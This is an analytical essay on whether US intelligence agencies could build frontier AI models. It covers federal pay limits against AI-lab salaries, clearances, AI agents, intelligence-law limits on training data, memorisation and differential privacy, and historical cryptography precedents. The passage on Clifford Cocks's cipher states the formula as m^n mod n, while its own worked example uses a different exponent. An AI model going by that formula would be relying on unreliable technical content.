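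Around Dallas, for example, the federal pay cap holds the top three steps of grade 15 to the same salary. NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for its staff in the area, starts grade 15 at $160,836 and adds about $5,360 with each step until the salary reaches the cap of $197,200 at step 8. Without the cap, step 10 would pay about $209,000. A senior scientist at the top of the scale can therefore gain experience for years without a real raise. The scale as a whole also rises slowly. Federal employees received a 1% increase for 2026, and location supplements stayed at their 2025 levels, according to OPM's *January 2026 Pay Adjustments*.

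The NSA and the other defence intelligence agencies use a similar scale but can pay more for scarce skills. In May 2023 the Pentagon approved higher pay supplements for selected science, engineering and cyber jobs after the NSA asked to update its own rates. MeriTalk quotes a Pentagon document that described private-sector pay for such people as "far outpacing" the government's.

The most generous published supplements go to people who break into foreign computer networks. The Department of Defense's *Targeted Local Market Supplement for Selected DCIPS Cyber Certified Work Roles* adds between 65% and 80% to base pay for three certified jobs, including exploitation analyst. At grade 13, pay in these jobs starts at $154,573, a third more than an ordinary grade-13 employee in Dallas earns. At grade 15, the 65% supplement brings pay to about $208,500 even on the lowest step, which is above the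 usual ceiling. The law allows the NSA's director to pay people who carry out the agency's cyber mission up to level II of the Executive Schedule, or $228,000, and named experts up to the vice president's official salary, which is just under $300,000.

An AI researcher might not qualify, since training a language model is only loosely part of a cyber mission. For other scientific and technical jobs, intelligence agencies can raise pay but must generally stay under level IV. The special rates therefore help mid-career staff most and do little for a senior researcher whose salary is already at the cap. Federal agencies can also create a limited number of senior scientific posts, which pay up to $228,000 according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST*.

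The NSA's advertisements follow this pattern. *Research Scientist / Computer Systems Researcher* (2026) offered $105,262 to $197,200 for work in Maryland. *Data Scientist* (2026) and an advertisement for research mathematicians (2026) both offered $132,751 to $197,200. All three jobs are open to people the agency ranks as experts, but the maximum pay for each is the level IV rate.

### What the labs pay

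The closest match to the NSA's research scientist job is probably that of a pretraining researcher at Anthropic. NSA research scientists work on AI, machine learning and high-performance computing, among other things. Serendipath's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training*, a recruitment site's copy of Anthropic's advertisement, gives a pay range of $350,000 to $850,000 for the pretraining job. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Knowledge Foundations* (2026) gave the same range for a different research job in May 2026.

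| Job | Employer | Advertised annual salary |
|---|---|---|
| Research scientist | NSA | $105,262 to $197,200 |
| Research mathematician | NSA | $132,751 to $197,200 |
| Staff software engineer | Anthropic | $320,000 to $405,000 |
| Pretraining researcher | Anthropic | $350,000 to $850,000 |

For the pretraining researcher and the NSA research scientist, the ratios of salary alone are:

bottom of the range: $350,000 ÷ $105,262 ≈ 3.3

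top of the range: $850,000 ÷ $197,200 ≈ 4.3

Anthropic's lowest salary for the job is 77% above the NSA's highest. The NSA job covers a wider field and may suit less experienced people. Living in San Francisco also costs more than living in Maryland, and a federal pension adds to the value of the NSA job. These differences might explain part of the gap, but they can hardly explain a three- or fourfold difference in pay.

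The gap also seems to be growing. An older Anthropic advertisement for a similar job, *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling*, had a maximum of $560,000 plus equity. The maximum in the newer advertisement is about 50% higher.

Employees at the labs get more from stock than from salary. OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune. That alone is 7.6 times the ordinary federal pay ceiling, and agencies have no stock to offer. Anthropic's staff costs in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to nearly $1.3 million per employee per year. That is well above its highest advertised research salary, so stock must account for much of it. These averages cover all employees, and leading researchers presumably get far more. But stock can lose its value. Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel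 if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless.

AI companies pay their most sought-after staff far more than ordinary salaries. OpenAI gave some researchers and engineers one-time bonuses of several million dollars in 2025, according to CTech. That year, Wilkins reported, companies offered individual experts hundreds of millions of dollars, and occasionally more than a billion, to leave competitors. Meta recruited one researcher with a package reportedly worth over $1 billion, a ninth of what the intelligence agencies wanted for their entire chip purchase. The researcher left after a year, Kabir writes. Offers of this size suggest that even companies with thousands of engineers consider a few people very hard to replace, though panic may have driven some of the bidding.

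A government could afford a good team if the law let it pay one. Suppose an agency hired 500 researchers and engineers, gave each a salary of $600,000, the middle of Anthropic's range, and added $1.5 million in cash to make up for the missing stock. The bill would be:

500 × ($600,000 + $1,500,000) = $1.05 billion a year

That is under 1% of the budgets of the two US intelligence programmes and about 4% of what OpenAI's research and training compute probably cost in 2026, so researchers are cheap compared with chips. But each of the 500 researchers would earn more than ten times as much as the NSA's best-paid ordinary scientists, and several times as much as the president. Congress would have to approve these salaries openly or hide them in a classified law, and the agency's other employees would soon find out about them.

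### Clearances, citizenship and secrecy

Recruits who accepted a government salary would still have to wait for a security clearance. The NSA normally requires a top-secret clearance, for which investigators examine a person's finances, foreign contacts, drug use and past. One data science job listed on ClearanceJobs, at the NSA's headquarters in Fort Meade, also requires a full polygraph examination. In early 2025 the agency that runs most federal background investigations took about eight months on average to finish a top-secret case, while a lab can hire someone in weeks. At recent growth rates, the largest training run would roughly triple in size in those eight months.

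Many of the best candidates could not apply. The NSA's job posting *Research Scientist / Computer Systems Researcher* (2026) limits applicants to US citizens and nationals. MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced the careers of leading AI researchers through their papers at a major conference. Among those working at US institutions in 2022, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Where people studied is only a rough guide to their citizenship, since many immigrants are naturalised later. Even so, the citizenship rule probably excludes a large share of the field, and some eligible researchers would face long inquiries into relatives abroad.

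AI labs don't require a particular citizenship for most jobs, and they can recruit in other countries. The Anthropic team that trains production models has advertised jobs in London as well as San Francisco. Britain's GCHQ could hire some people in London whom the NSA could not, but it requires British citizenship, so each ally recruits from a smaller pool than the labs do.

An agency could avoid part of this problem because pretraining relies mainly on public text. A government laboratory could employ foreign researchers without clearances to pretrain a model on an unclassified network. It could then move the finished weights to a classified network, where cleared staff would fine-tune the model with secret material. The US national laboratories already employ many foreign scientists on open research. But an agency might not accept this arrangement for a model it expected to be among the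 most powerful in the world, because a foreign intelligence service would try to place someone on the team. A secret project could not use this arrangement, since too many people without clearances would know about the project.

Secrecy also keeps researchers from building a public reputation. Intelligence staff must submit writing related to their work for official review, even after they leave, and they may be unable to tell a later employer what they achieved. This disadvantage was larger when companies published most of their important results. Leading labs now keep their training methods private too, but their researchers can still point to a famous product and name the team they worked on.

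Job security was once a good reason to accept a lower salary, but the government weakened it in 2025. The Washington Post reported in May that the CIA planned to cut about 1,200 positions over several years, and that the NSA and other agencies planned to cut thousands more. Later press reports put the NSA's reduction at around 2,000 people. ODNI announced in August that it would cut its staff by more than 40%. Much of the reduction came through early retirement, voluntary departures and reduced hiring, so the agencies did not choose everyone who left. People with good offers elsewhere are the most likely to take a payment to resign, and people with AI skills had very good offers in 2025.

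### Why some people would still come

The NSA has recruited strong mathematicians for decades at salaries well below those in finance. Many accounts describe it as the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and for years it was ahead of universities in parts of cryptography. It could offer difficult problems that existed nowhere else, equally strong colleagues and a sense of service. For most mathematicians the alternative was a university, which often paid less. AI labs have changed that comparison by offering mathematicians and physicists hard problems and much higher pay.

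The NSA still looks for people with relevant skills, and says its data scientists' work includes AI engineering and "ML Ops" engineering, which means keeping machine learning systems running. Such staff could run and adapt a company's model, and perhaps train a modest one. Few of them will have managed a frontier training run, because hardly anyone outside the labs has.

Commentators disagree about how far a sense of mission can make up for lower pay. In September 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, argued in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that the US government should build its own AI, and that staff who cared about the mission would cost it less. Lockwood called that idea "patently absurd" in *A critique of the call for public AI*. Lockwood, who worked on supercomputers at a national laboratory before moving to Microsoft, claims to believe in the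 mission more than most people in large technology companies. Lockwood argued that the government would keep losing AI experts until it offered not only competitive pay but also a clear mission and a workplace that supported its best performers.

Lockwood's employer competes with any public AI programme, and Lockwood admits in the post to being neither an AI nor a policy expert. But the argument about staff draws on direct experience, and it gives reason to doubt that contractors will solve the pay problem. Lockwood used to work at the Energy Department's computing centre at Berkeley. The University of California runs the centre, so its staff are not on the federal pay scale, but they still leave for industry.

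However, some lab researchers will evidently accept a large pay cut for public work they consider important. The best example is Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, which has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its advertised salaries go up to about £145,000, which is more than the ordinary civil service pays but far less than the labs do. But the institute publishes much of its research and recruits people who want to make AI safer, and a spy agency building a secret model would appeal to fewer of them. Labs also use their mission to recruit, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried that the company's stock attracts people who care more about money.

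Contractors have more freedom than agencies to set pay. Under many contracts, the government limits how much of an employee's salary it will reimburse, but that limit was about $650,000 in 2024, more than three times the federal pay ceiling, and agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers. The NSA has long relied on the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses to employ mathematicians who work on codebreaking. A similar institute for AI could offer salaries within Anthropic's range, but not stock. Ordinary contractors do not pay that much now. The Fort Meade job on ClearanceJobs, apparently with a contractor, offered $128,000 to $185,000, less than the top of the NSA's own scale.

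Under exchange schemes, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies can bring in company employees on temporary assignment while the company keeps paying them, which avoids the government salary ceiling. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time reserve officers, including OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, and its former research chief, Bob McGrew. That December the Trump administration announced the US Tech Force, which aims to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms with help from large technology companies. It advertised salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000, which are within the normal government limits.

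Officials can learn from these schemes how to buy and use AI, and a senior adviser might save an agency from an expensive mistake. But the schemes are a poor way to assemble a training team. Visitors from a lab have signed confidentiality agreements that forbid them to share its methods, and the lab has little reason to lend its best people to a competitor. Part-time executives will also be unavailable when a training run fails at night.

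Notes on Lockwood's website suggest that government should accept the turnover. It could plan for people to leave after a few years, as universities do with young researchers, and use sabbaticals and joint appointments to bring in more experienced ones. That suits many scientific projects, but frontier training is harder to run this way because much of what the team knows is unwritten and leaves with its members. A government could also try to put a lab's existing staff under its direction, but no agency has the power to do that by itself.

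### Could AI agents replace the researchers?

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, might reduce the need for all these people. An agent can write training code, start experiments, read the results and propose the next test. Citizenship requirements, polygraphs and salary caps don't apply to it. An agency would pay for it out of its computing budget, and Congress approves money for equipment more readily than million-dollar salaries for officials.

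Labs already use agents heavily in their own work. More than 80% of the production code that Anthropic merges comes through its model Claude, according to *Anthropic*, a note for investors (Rolfes, 2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports on the company's stock-market filing of November 2026, in which internal estimates indicated that Anthropic might "imminently" reach the point its safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, with the warning that the company will lose to rivals if the plan fails.

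A company selling shares benefits from making its technology sound powerful, but the passage about acceleration is in the filing's section on risks, and a company can face lawsuits over misleading statements in a filing. The figure for code is less informative than it looks, because writing code is only part of research and someone still has to choose which experiments get chips. Still, a small team with good agents could quite plausibly do in 2026 what took several hundred people in 2023. If agents made each researcher ten times as productive, 30 people could do as much as Anthropic's entire staff did at the end of 2023.

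But the best agents belong to the labs. A lab can use a new model in its own research before any customer gets it, and it can refuse to sell access. AI companies' standard terms generally forbid customers to use their models to develop competing ones, so a government would have to negotiate an exception or compel one. Companies have good reason to care about this restriction. Fried reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules, and that some outside experts think much of this was distillation. An agency that relied on a company's agents for research could also lose access to them in the middle of a project, as parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

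An agency could instead run an open-weight agent on its own machines, where no company could withdraw it. But that agent would be weaker at research than the ones the labs have. Some of the strongest open-weight models are also Chinese, and an American intelligence agency would be reluctant to use one to write the code for its most sensitive project.

AI agents do not automatically give an agency the private knowledge of the lab that built them, either. A model learns mostly from public text and from tasks its developer sets. Its training data may include every published paper on pretraining but no records of Anthropic's unpublished failed experiments, which the company has every reason to keep out of a product it sells. An agency's agents would have to repeat many of those experiments. They could work faster than people, but each experiment would still require chips, and the $9 billion cluster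 would have about a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

AI agents also speed up research at the labs. If they made an agency's 30 researchers ten times as productive, they would do much the same for the hundreds of researchers at a lab, who have more chips and better agents. The agency could build a model as good as the best from an earlier year with far fewer people than the labs needed at the time. But it would probably still fall further behind the current frontier, because the labs would be speeding up at least as much.

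## Training data and intelligence law

An agency with enough chips and researchers would still need trillions of words of training text, and intelligence law restricts what it can do with text about Americans. Herrera gave that law as one of two reasons the NSA could not have created a large language model. But the law hinders training on intercepted communications much more than training on public text, the source of most of frontier models' broad knowledge.

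### How the rules treat a piece of information

The main authority is *Executive Order 12333*, which President Reagan issued in 1981 and later presidents amended. It allows intelligence agencies to collect, retain or disseminate information about US persons only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. Each agency has its own procedures, known as its Attorney General guidelines. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, groups made up mostly of them, and most companies incorporated in the United States.

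Suppose the NSA intercepts an email from an arms dealer abroad to a supplier in Ohio. *The Collection Fallacy*, a law journal article by Tal Feldman (2026), explains that the agency has generally "collected" the email once it receives it. Data that merely passes through its systems does not count. The Pentagon's guidelines, which cover the NSA, normally allow the agency to keep unevaluated information about a US person for up to five years and require it to limit who sees it. An analyst who searches such material must have a reason connected to the mission, keep the search narrow and justify it in writing.

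If the email turns out to matter, the agency can share its contents in a report, but it typically replaces the supplier's name with a label such as "USP1". A reader who wants the name must formally ask for it, and the agency records the request, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026). For intercepts, the NSA also follows an annex, the Department of Defense's *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2021). NSA staff presume that anyone in the United States is a US person, and that anyone abroad or whose location is unknown is not, unless they have specific information that indicates otherwise.

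A training set taken from the web will contain information about US persons, a category that includes American companies as well as people. They appear in news stories, court records, staff pages and forum posts. If only one page in a hundred named an American person or company, a billion pages would include ten million that did. No agency could reliably filter them all out, and a model trained without any pages about Congress or Microsoft would not be very useful.

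But the order does not forbid an agency from using this text. The approved procedures must permit agencies to collect, retain and disseminate publicly available information about US persons, and the order separately authorises research and development of technical systems for an agency's missions. The agency would need an authorised purpose, and its lawyers would have to work out how rules written for files and messages apply to a billion web pages. This would add expense and delay, possibly a long delay, and could lead to conditions that no company faces. Herrera may have been thinking of stricter internal rules, or of the NSA's own intercepts.

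Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote that the United States "cannot replicate" the technology it buys. In Nguyen and Horowitz (2026), *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, he says the country depends on companies because they built the computing power and the models, and he does not mention restrictions on training data.

### The 2024 guidance

In November 2024 ODNI released the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance Regarding the Acquisition and Use of Foundation AI Models*, which was the first guidance on how the existing rules apply to these models. It supplements the order and the guidelines. Feldman writes that ODNI guidance is close to mandatory in practice.

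An agency that acquires a company's model does not generally "collect" the data used to train it. That can change if the agency is able to access the data in its original form and has both the authority and the intention to do so. Companies rarely hand over their training sets, so an agency can buy a model trained on text about millions of Americans without owing each of them the duties that come with collection.

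Stricter rules apply when an agency adds its own data. "Covered information" is the data to which an agency's guidelines apply, including US person information. An agency that fine-tunes a model on covered information it has collected must follow its guidelines on use, querying, retention and dissemination. The same applies if it connects the model to a database of such information without changing the weights. Before fine-tuning on material obtained under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), an agency should also coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI. The guidance does not authorise agencies to share a model trained on intelligence data, even with each other.

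Prompting a model can also create legal duties. If the model returns information the agency does not already hold, and an analyst saves or uses that information, the agency should presume it has collected new information. If the agency has fine-tuned the model on data collected under Executive Order 12333, the order's query rules also apply to prompts.

Training from scratch gets only passing mentions. An agency that trained its own model would have the training set on its own machines in its original form, so it could not rely on the reasoning that protects a buyer of a trained model. It would have to justify collecting and keeping the text, which it probably could do for public web pages.

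### Feldman's objection, and where it is too strong

Feldman is a Yale law student and former federal AI engineer who planned to spend a summer on OpenAI's legal policy team, according to the Just Security profile *Tal Feldman*. The OpenAI connection doesn't obviously bias the article, since it calls for agencies to depend less on companies.

Feldman argues that the guidelines assume separate records that an agency can find, hand over or delete, while training turns records into small changes across billions of weights. An agency that must delete one document has no reliable way to remove its influence short of retraining, so it might have to discard the model. The dissemination rules could require every user to have permission to see the entire training set, and an agency cannot share only part of a model. Rules about queries are also hard to apply, because a prompt does not look up a specific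 record. FISA and the Privacy Act impose similar duties, and people can sue the government under both.

An agency's lawyers will advise against training at all because nobody knows how to fulfil the legal duties that apply. The agency then buys a commercial model that it cannot properly inspect or adapt. Feldman concludes that agencies "will be unable to train or fine-tune models internally" until the law changes.

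That conclusion goes further than the guidance does. The duties apply "where applicable", which may leave lawyers room to decide that some of them do not fit a model. Feldman considers this reading and replies that a cautious general counsel would not rely on it. That is a fair prediction, but it does not settle whether the law permits the reading. The duties also depend on the data. Feldman's own example, Scale AI's Defense Llama, is a version of Meta's Llama that already runs on classified networks. It was fine-tuned on military doctrine, humanitarian law and intelligence guides, which seldom contain private information about Americans.

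The claim that models do not store records is also only partly true. If the same phone number follows the same name many times in the training text, the model may learn the number. Feldman acknowledges this problem, called memorisation, and cites work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. They gave models the beginning of a passage from the training data and checked whether the models continued it word for word. GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, could reproduce at least 1% of its training data this way. Larger models memorised more, and models were more likely to memorise passages that were repeated more often in the training data. Intelligence files might be especially prone to memorisation, because a target's phone number or address can recur in thousands of messages.

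Developers can reduce the risk. Katherine Lee and colleagues found that removing duplicates from the training data made models produce memorised text about ten times less often. Ahmed Frikha and colleagues report that altering a model's internal features cut leaks of personal information to zero while preserving over 99% of the model's usefulness. Such results hold for the attacks the researchers tried, and someone may later find a better attack.

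Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. During training, the developer limits how far any one document can move the weights and adds random noise. If D and D′ are training sets that differ by one document, then for any set S of possible models:

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

If ε and δ are small, training without the document would have been almost as likely to produce the same model. With ε at 0.1 and a negligible δ, including the document can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%. An agency could then argue persuasively that deleting the document did not require deleting the model. But if an American appears in 50 documents, including all of them can raise the probability by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148, which leaves that person with almost no protection. The noise also makes the model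 less capable. VaultGemma, a small model that Google pretrained with differential privacy in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models of its size from roughly five years earlier.

Feldman proposes a safe harbour, a set of conditions that would exempt a model from the full rules. The agency would have to show that the model does not memorise, let testers attack it, and filter personal information out of its answers. In the longer term, Feldman wants the guidelines to distinguish between storing a document and learning from it, and to regulate what a user sees.

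A safe harbour makes sense for models with a strong differential privacy guarantee. It is harder to defend for models that rely on filters, because anyone who obtains the weights can run them without the filter. A test for memorised text would also miss a danger that Just Security describes. A model can infer who "USP1" is from several reports, even though no document in its training data identifies the person and nobody has filed a request for the name. Filtering every name would prevent some of this, but analysts need foreign names, so the filter would have to identify which people are American.

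### Whether the guidance still applies

Government lawyers were supposed to review the guidance every six months, but Feldman found no published revision. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security "and associated guidance". The new memorandum does not name the 2024 guidance, which agencies had written to accompany the Biden policy, so it is unclear whether that guidance is still in effect.

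The U.S. Intelligence Community's website still listed the document afterwards, in both a July 2026 copy of its *AI Ethics* page and a November copy. By November the page was titled *SI Ethics* and used "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI" throughout. The listing is weak evidence that the guidance remains in force, because both copies also list the Biden administration's AI framework, which Just Security describes as rescinded.

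Trump's memorandum also required a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due by early September. The annex could have changed the rules without the public knowing. Executive Order 12333 and the guidelines bind the agencies with or without the 2024 document, which limits how much such a change would matter.

Under the new memorandum, agencies should normally adapt commercial or open-source technology, but they can develop their own models where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. The White House also told agencies to start exchanging data and models with each other within 120 days. If the exchanges include models trained on intelligence data, lawyers will have to settle the sharing question that the 2024 guidance left open.

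### Three ways to build an analyst's assistant

Suppose an agency wants an assistant to answer analysts' questions about a smuggling network. The agency has two million intercepted messages, many in a dialect that people rarely write down. A year later, its lawyers discover that one sender was an American and order staff to delete 300 of the messages.

Training from scratch would be the worst choice. The agency would spend billions of dollars training a model on public text, and the model would contain no information about the network until the agency added the intercepts. If it mixed them into pretraining, the deletion order might force it to repeat the whole run.

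Fine-tuning an open-weight model on the messages would teach it the dialect and some of the facts. The agency would need an authorised purpose and a legal review, and would have to treat prompts as queries. If it kept a clean copy of the original model, it could comply with the deletion order by removing the 300 messages and fine-tuning that copy again, which might take hours or days. Feldman is right that only retraining removes a document reliably, but here the agency would not have to repeat the original training. Controlling access would be harder, because an analyst allowed to see only some of the messages might need a separate version of the model.

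The agency could instead leave a purchased model unchanged and let it search the messages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When an analyst asks a question, a search program finds relevant messages that the analyst has permission to read. The model uses them to write an answer with citations, and the system then discards the text. To comply with the deletion order, staff would delete 300 records from a database. Feldman recommended this method in a 2025 Just Security article, *The Law Already Supports AI in Government*, and now regards it as legally safer but less capable than a model fine-tuned for the mission. The method is also slower, depends on a well-kept database and may handle the dialect badly. The company's contract may also limit how the agency uses the model on Americans' data.

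Retrieval also helps analysts cite sources, which they must do in finished reports so that readers can check them. Nobody can reliably trace a statement from a model's weights to a particular message. But retrieval does not solve the privacy problem. The usual query rules apply when an analyst types an American's name or email address, whereas a model that searches by meaning can find the same person from a question that names no one, such as who is organising a protest. According to Just Security, the method's value as a safeguard is unproven, and the government has not disclosed whether it uses retrieval.

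The agency would probably do best to fine-tune a model on a reviewed sample of messages to teach it the dialect, and to use retrieval for the facts. Israel's military has reportedly trained a model on intercepts, so such training is practical where the law allows it. None of these options requires an American agency to pretrain a frontier model, and the two cheaper ones give it more of what it wants.

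### Public text and copyright

An agency could start from the same public web text as everyone else to give a model general ability. FineWeb, an open dataset that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, has about 15 trillion tokens of cleaned English web text, more than seven times what Meta used for Llama 2. Labs add a lot to such text, including licensed archives, problems written by paid experts and, where their policies allow it, conversations with customers. An agency could buy some of this data, but it has far fewer users to collect conversations from than OpenAI, which has a billion.

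Copyright law is more lenient for the government than for companies. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per book for about 500,000 books. The judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. American courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement and order a company to stop using the copies.

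Copyright owners can sue the US government only in the Court of Federal Claims and only for money, so they cannot get a court order to stop it from using their work. The same law protects contractors who copy with the government's authorisation. At the usual statutory minimum of $750 per work, 500,000 books would cost $375 million, a quarter of Anthropic's settlement. Authors would also struggle to sue over a secret training set. Copyright is therefore a smaller obstacle for a government agency than for a private lab, although the savings are small compared with the cost of chips.

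### What secret data would add

Agencies hold material that no company can buy, such as private conversations in dozens of languages, foreign malware and decades of classified analysis. The amount can be enormous. Under Executive Order 12333 agencies may collect overseas data in bulk, and a programme called SOMALGET recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. If 400,000 people each spent ten minutes a day on calls, at 150 words a minute, the system would have held:

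400,000 × 10 × 150 × 30 = 18 billion words

That is about 24 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of FineWeb. In a region with a thousand times as many people, the same method would produce more text than FineWeb every month, so intercepts can't be dismissed on quantity alone.

The content of intercepted calls is a better reason to doubt their value as training data. Most calls are about family, work and other everyday matters, and transcribing them adds errors. They would help a model understand slang and neglected dialects, but they contain few worked proofs, well-documented programs or careful explanations of science. They also lack the checkable answers that much reinforcement learning needs.

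Other classified records might be more useful. An agency could train a model to forecast by giving it old assessments and scoring its predictions against what happened later. Malware and the agency's own hacking tools could improve a model's cyber skills. But these collections are probably small compared with pretraining datasets, and companies can build similar exercises from old news and public software flaws.

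In 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained a model on 363 billion tokens of financial documents, many from its own collection, and 345 billion tokens of general text. Other researchers then found that GPT-4, a much larger general model, outperformed it on several financial tests, including one that required calculations from company reports. An agency that pretrained a modest model on its own archive could easily find that a commercial model does better, even on intelligence work.

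## What earlier technologies show

Intelligence agencies have been years ahead of the public before, which leads some people to suspect that the NSA has a secret frontier model. The best-documented examples come from cryptography, where governments kept some advances secret for decades.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Printing, delivering and guarding keys was a large expense for an army with thousands of radios. James Ellis, an engineer at Britain's GCHQ, looked for a way to avoid this expense. He had read an old Bell Labs report on telephone secrecy, in which the receiver adds noise to the line and later subtracts it, so the sender needs no key. In a January 1970 paper, Ellis proved that something similar was possible in principle for written messages, but he could not find a practical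 method.

Clifford Cocks, a young number theorist, joined GCHQ in September 1973 and heard about the problem from a colleague. By Cocks's own account, the solution took one evening at home, without pen and paper, because staff could not write down secret work outside the office. In Cocks's method, the receiver picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product, n. To send a number m, the sender computes:

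c = m^n mod n

This means raising m to the power n and keeping the remainder after division by n. A receiver who knows p and q can undo the step quickly. Anyone else has to find p and q from n, and no publicly known method does that in a reasonable time on ordinary computers if n is large enough. With p = 3 and q = 11, n is 33, and the message 2 becomes 8. To recover the message, the receiver works out that 8^7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 11 and that 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The only number below 33 that fits both is 2.

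Cocks wrote this up in a short note in November 1973. In 1974 a colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and the same key-exchange method in 1976. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found RSA, a slightly more general version of Cocks's method. GCHQ was therefore ahead by about six years on the idea, three and a half on encryption and two on key exchange. It disclosed the work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

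GCHQ did very little with its lead. Computers in the 1970s were too slow for the methods to be attractive, and the papers GCHQ has released contain nothing on digital signatures, which Diffie and Hellman described in their 1976 paper. Companies brought public-key cryptography to a mass market, above all when Netscape built it into its web browser in the mid-1990s. By the time GCHQ revealed its work, millions of people were using the public version.

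### The standard that the NSA strengthened

In 1973 the US National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, invited proposals for a cipher that banks and civilian agencies could use. IBM submitted the only strong candidate, and the NSA evaluated it. The resulting Data Encryption Standard (DES) took effect in 1977. DES encrypts text in 64-bit blocks over 16 rounds. In each round, eight small tables called S-boxes replace groups of six bits with groups of four. The designers would not explain how they had chosen the tables, and many academics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them.

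In 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new attack, differential cryptanalysis, that made the suspicion look mistaken. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and counts how often particular differences appear in the output. If the S-boxes pass some differences along more often than others, the counts reveal parts of the key. DES resisted the attack surprisingly well. The best version needed 2^47 chosen messages, or about 1.1 petabytes of text, and small changes to the S-boxes made the cipher much easier to break.

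Don Coppersmith of IBM explained the reason in 1994. IBM's designers had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. The NSA also knew about it, and asked IBM to keep it quiet because it worked against many other ciphers. IBM and the NSA kept it secret for at least 16 years. This was a longer lead than GCHQ's, but the NSA shared it with a company whose researchers had found the attack themselves.

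The NSA's knowledge probably had gaps. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, and the S-boxes offer no special protection against it. Either the NSA did not know about this attack or the agency did not tell IBM. The NSA had also persuaded IBM to accept a short key of 56 bits, so anyone with enough hardware could try every key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

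A later NSA lead over outside researchers seems to have been shorter. In 1993 NIST published SHA, an NSA design that condenses a file into a short fingerprint. In 1995 the NSA had it changed to correct a flaw that it did not explain, and in 1998 two French researchers published an attack on the original version. By then many universities had cryptographers. When NIST replaced DES, it held an open international competition, which two Belgians won.

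### Technologies that the state started and companies spread

In most other fields, the state has started technologies more often than it has kept a lead in them. The internet began with money from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). The engineering firm BBN built the machines that routed data around ARPA's network, which carried its first message in October 1969. Private industry did not see the network's value at once. AT&T, the largest American telephone company, turned down an offer to take it over in the early 1970s. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn then designed the common rules that let different networks exchange data, and ARPA's network adopted them in 1983.

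The National Science Foundation paid for the main American network from the mid-1980s until 1995, when commercial providers took over. The World Wide Web came from CERN, a physics laboratory that European governments fund. Companies made the internet and the web cheap and widespread by selling routers, laying cable and writing browsers for ordinary people. Intelligence agencies became heavy users of the internet, but they had to buy most of the equipment and services.

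Satellite navigation needed far more public money. The Pentagon approved the Global Positioning System (GPS) in 1973, contractors launched the first satellite in 1978, and the system became fully operational in 1995. Engineers had to put atomic clocks in orbit, because a timing error of one millionth of a second shifts a measured distance by 300 metres. No company would have paid for the system without a way to charge users.

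The US military developed GPS, but companies soon made better and cheaper receivers. During the 1991 Gulf War the military had too few of its own, so it bought thousands of civilian ones and temporarily stopped degrading the civilian signal its troops now depended on. The government stopped degrading it for good in 2000, and chipmakers later put receivers into almost every phone. The US government still owns and runs the satellites. GPS shows that a state can keep an expensive technology going for decades if nobody else has a reason to pay for it, but companies already have strong reasons to pay for frontier models.

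State agencies also paid for much of the early work on language technology. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated about 60 Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words. The CIA, the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation supported further work because they had more Russian text than their translators could handle. In 1966 an expert committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding stopped. ARPA then spent about $15 million on speech recognition between 1971 and 1976. A system from Carnegie Mellon University met the target of a 1,000-word vocabulary, but ARPA still ended the programme.

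Some of the mathematics came from codebreaking. In the 1960s Leonard Baum and Lloyd Welch of the Institute for Defense Analyses, the NSA's non-profit contractor, developed a way to fit a model of hidden states to a sequence of observations. Speech researchers, including a group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek, used such models to infer words from sound. Jelinek's group combined them with a simple language model that predicted each word from the two before it:

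P(next word | previous two words) ≈ count of the three-word sequence ÷ count of the first two words

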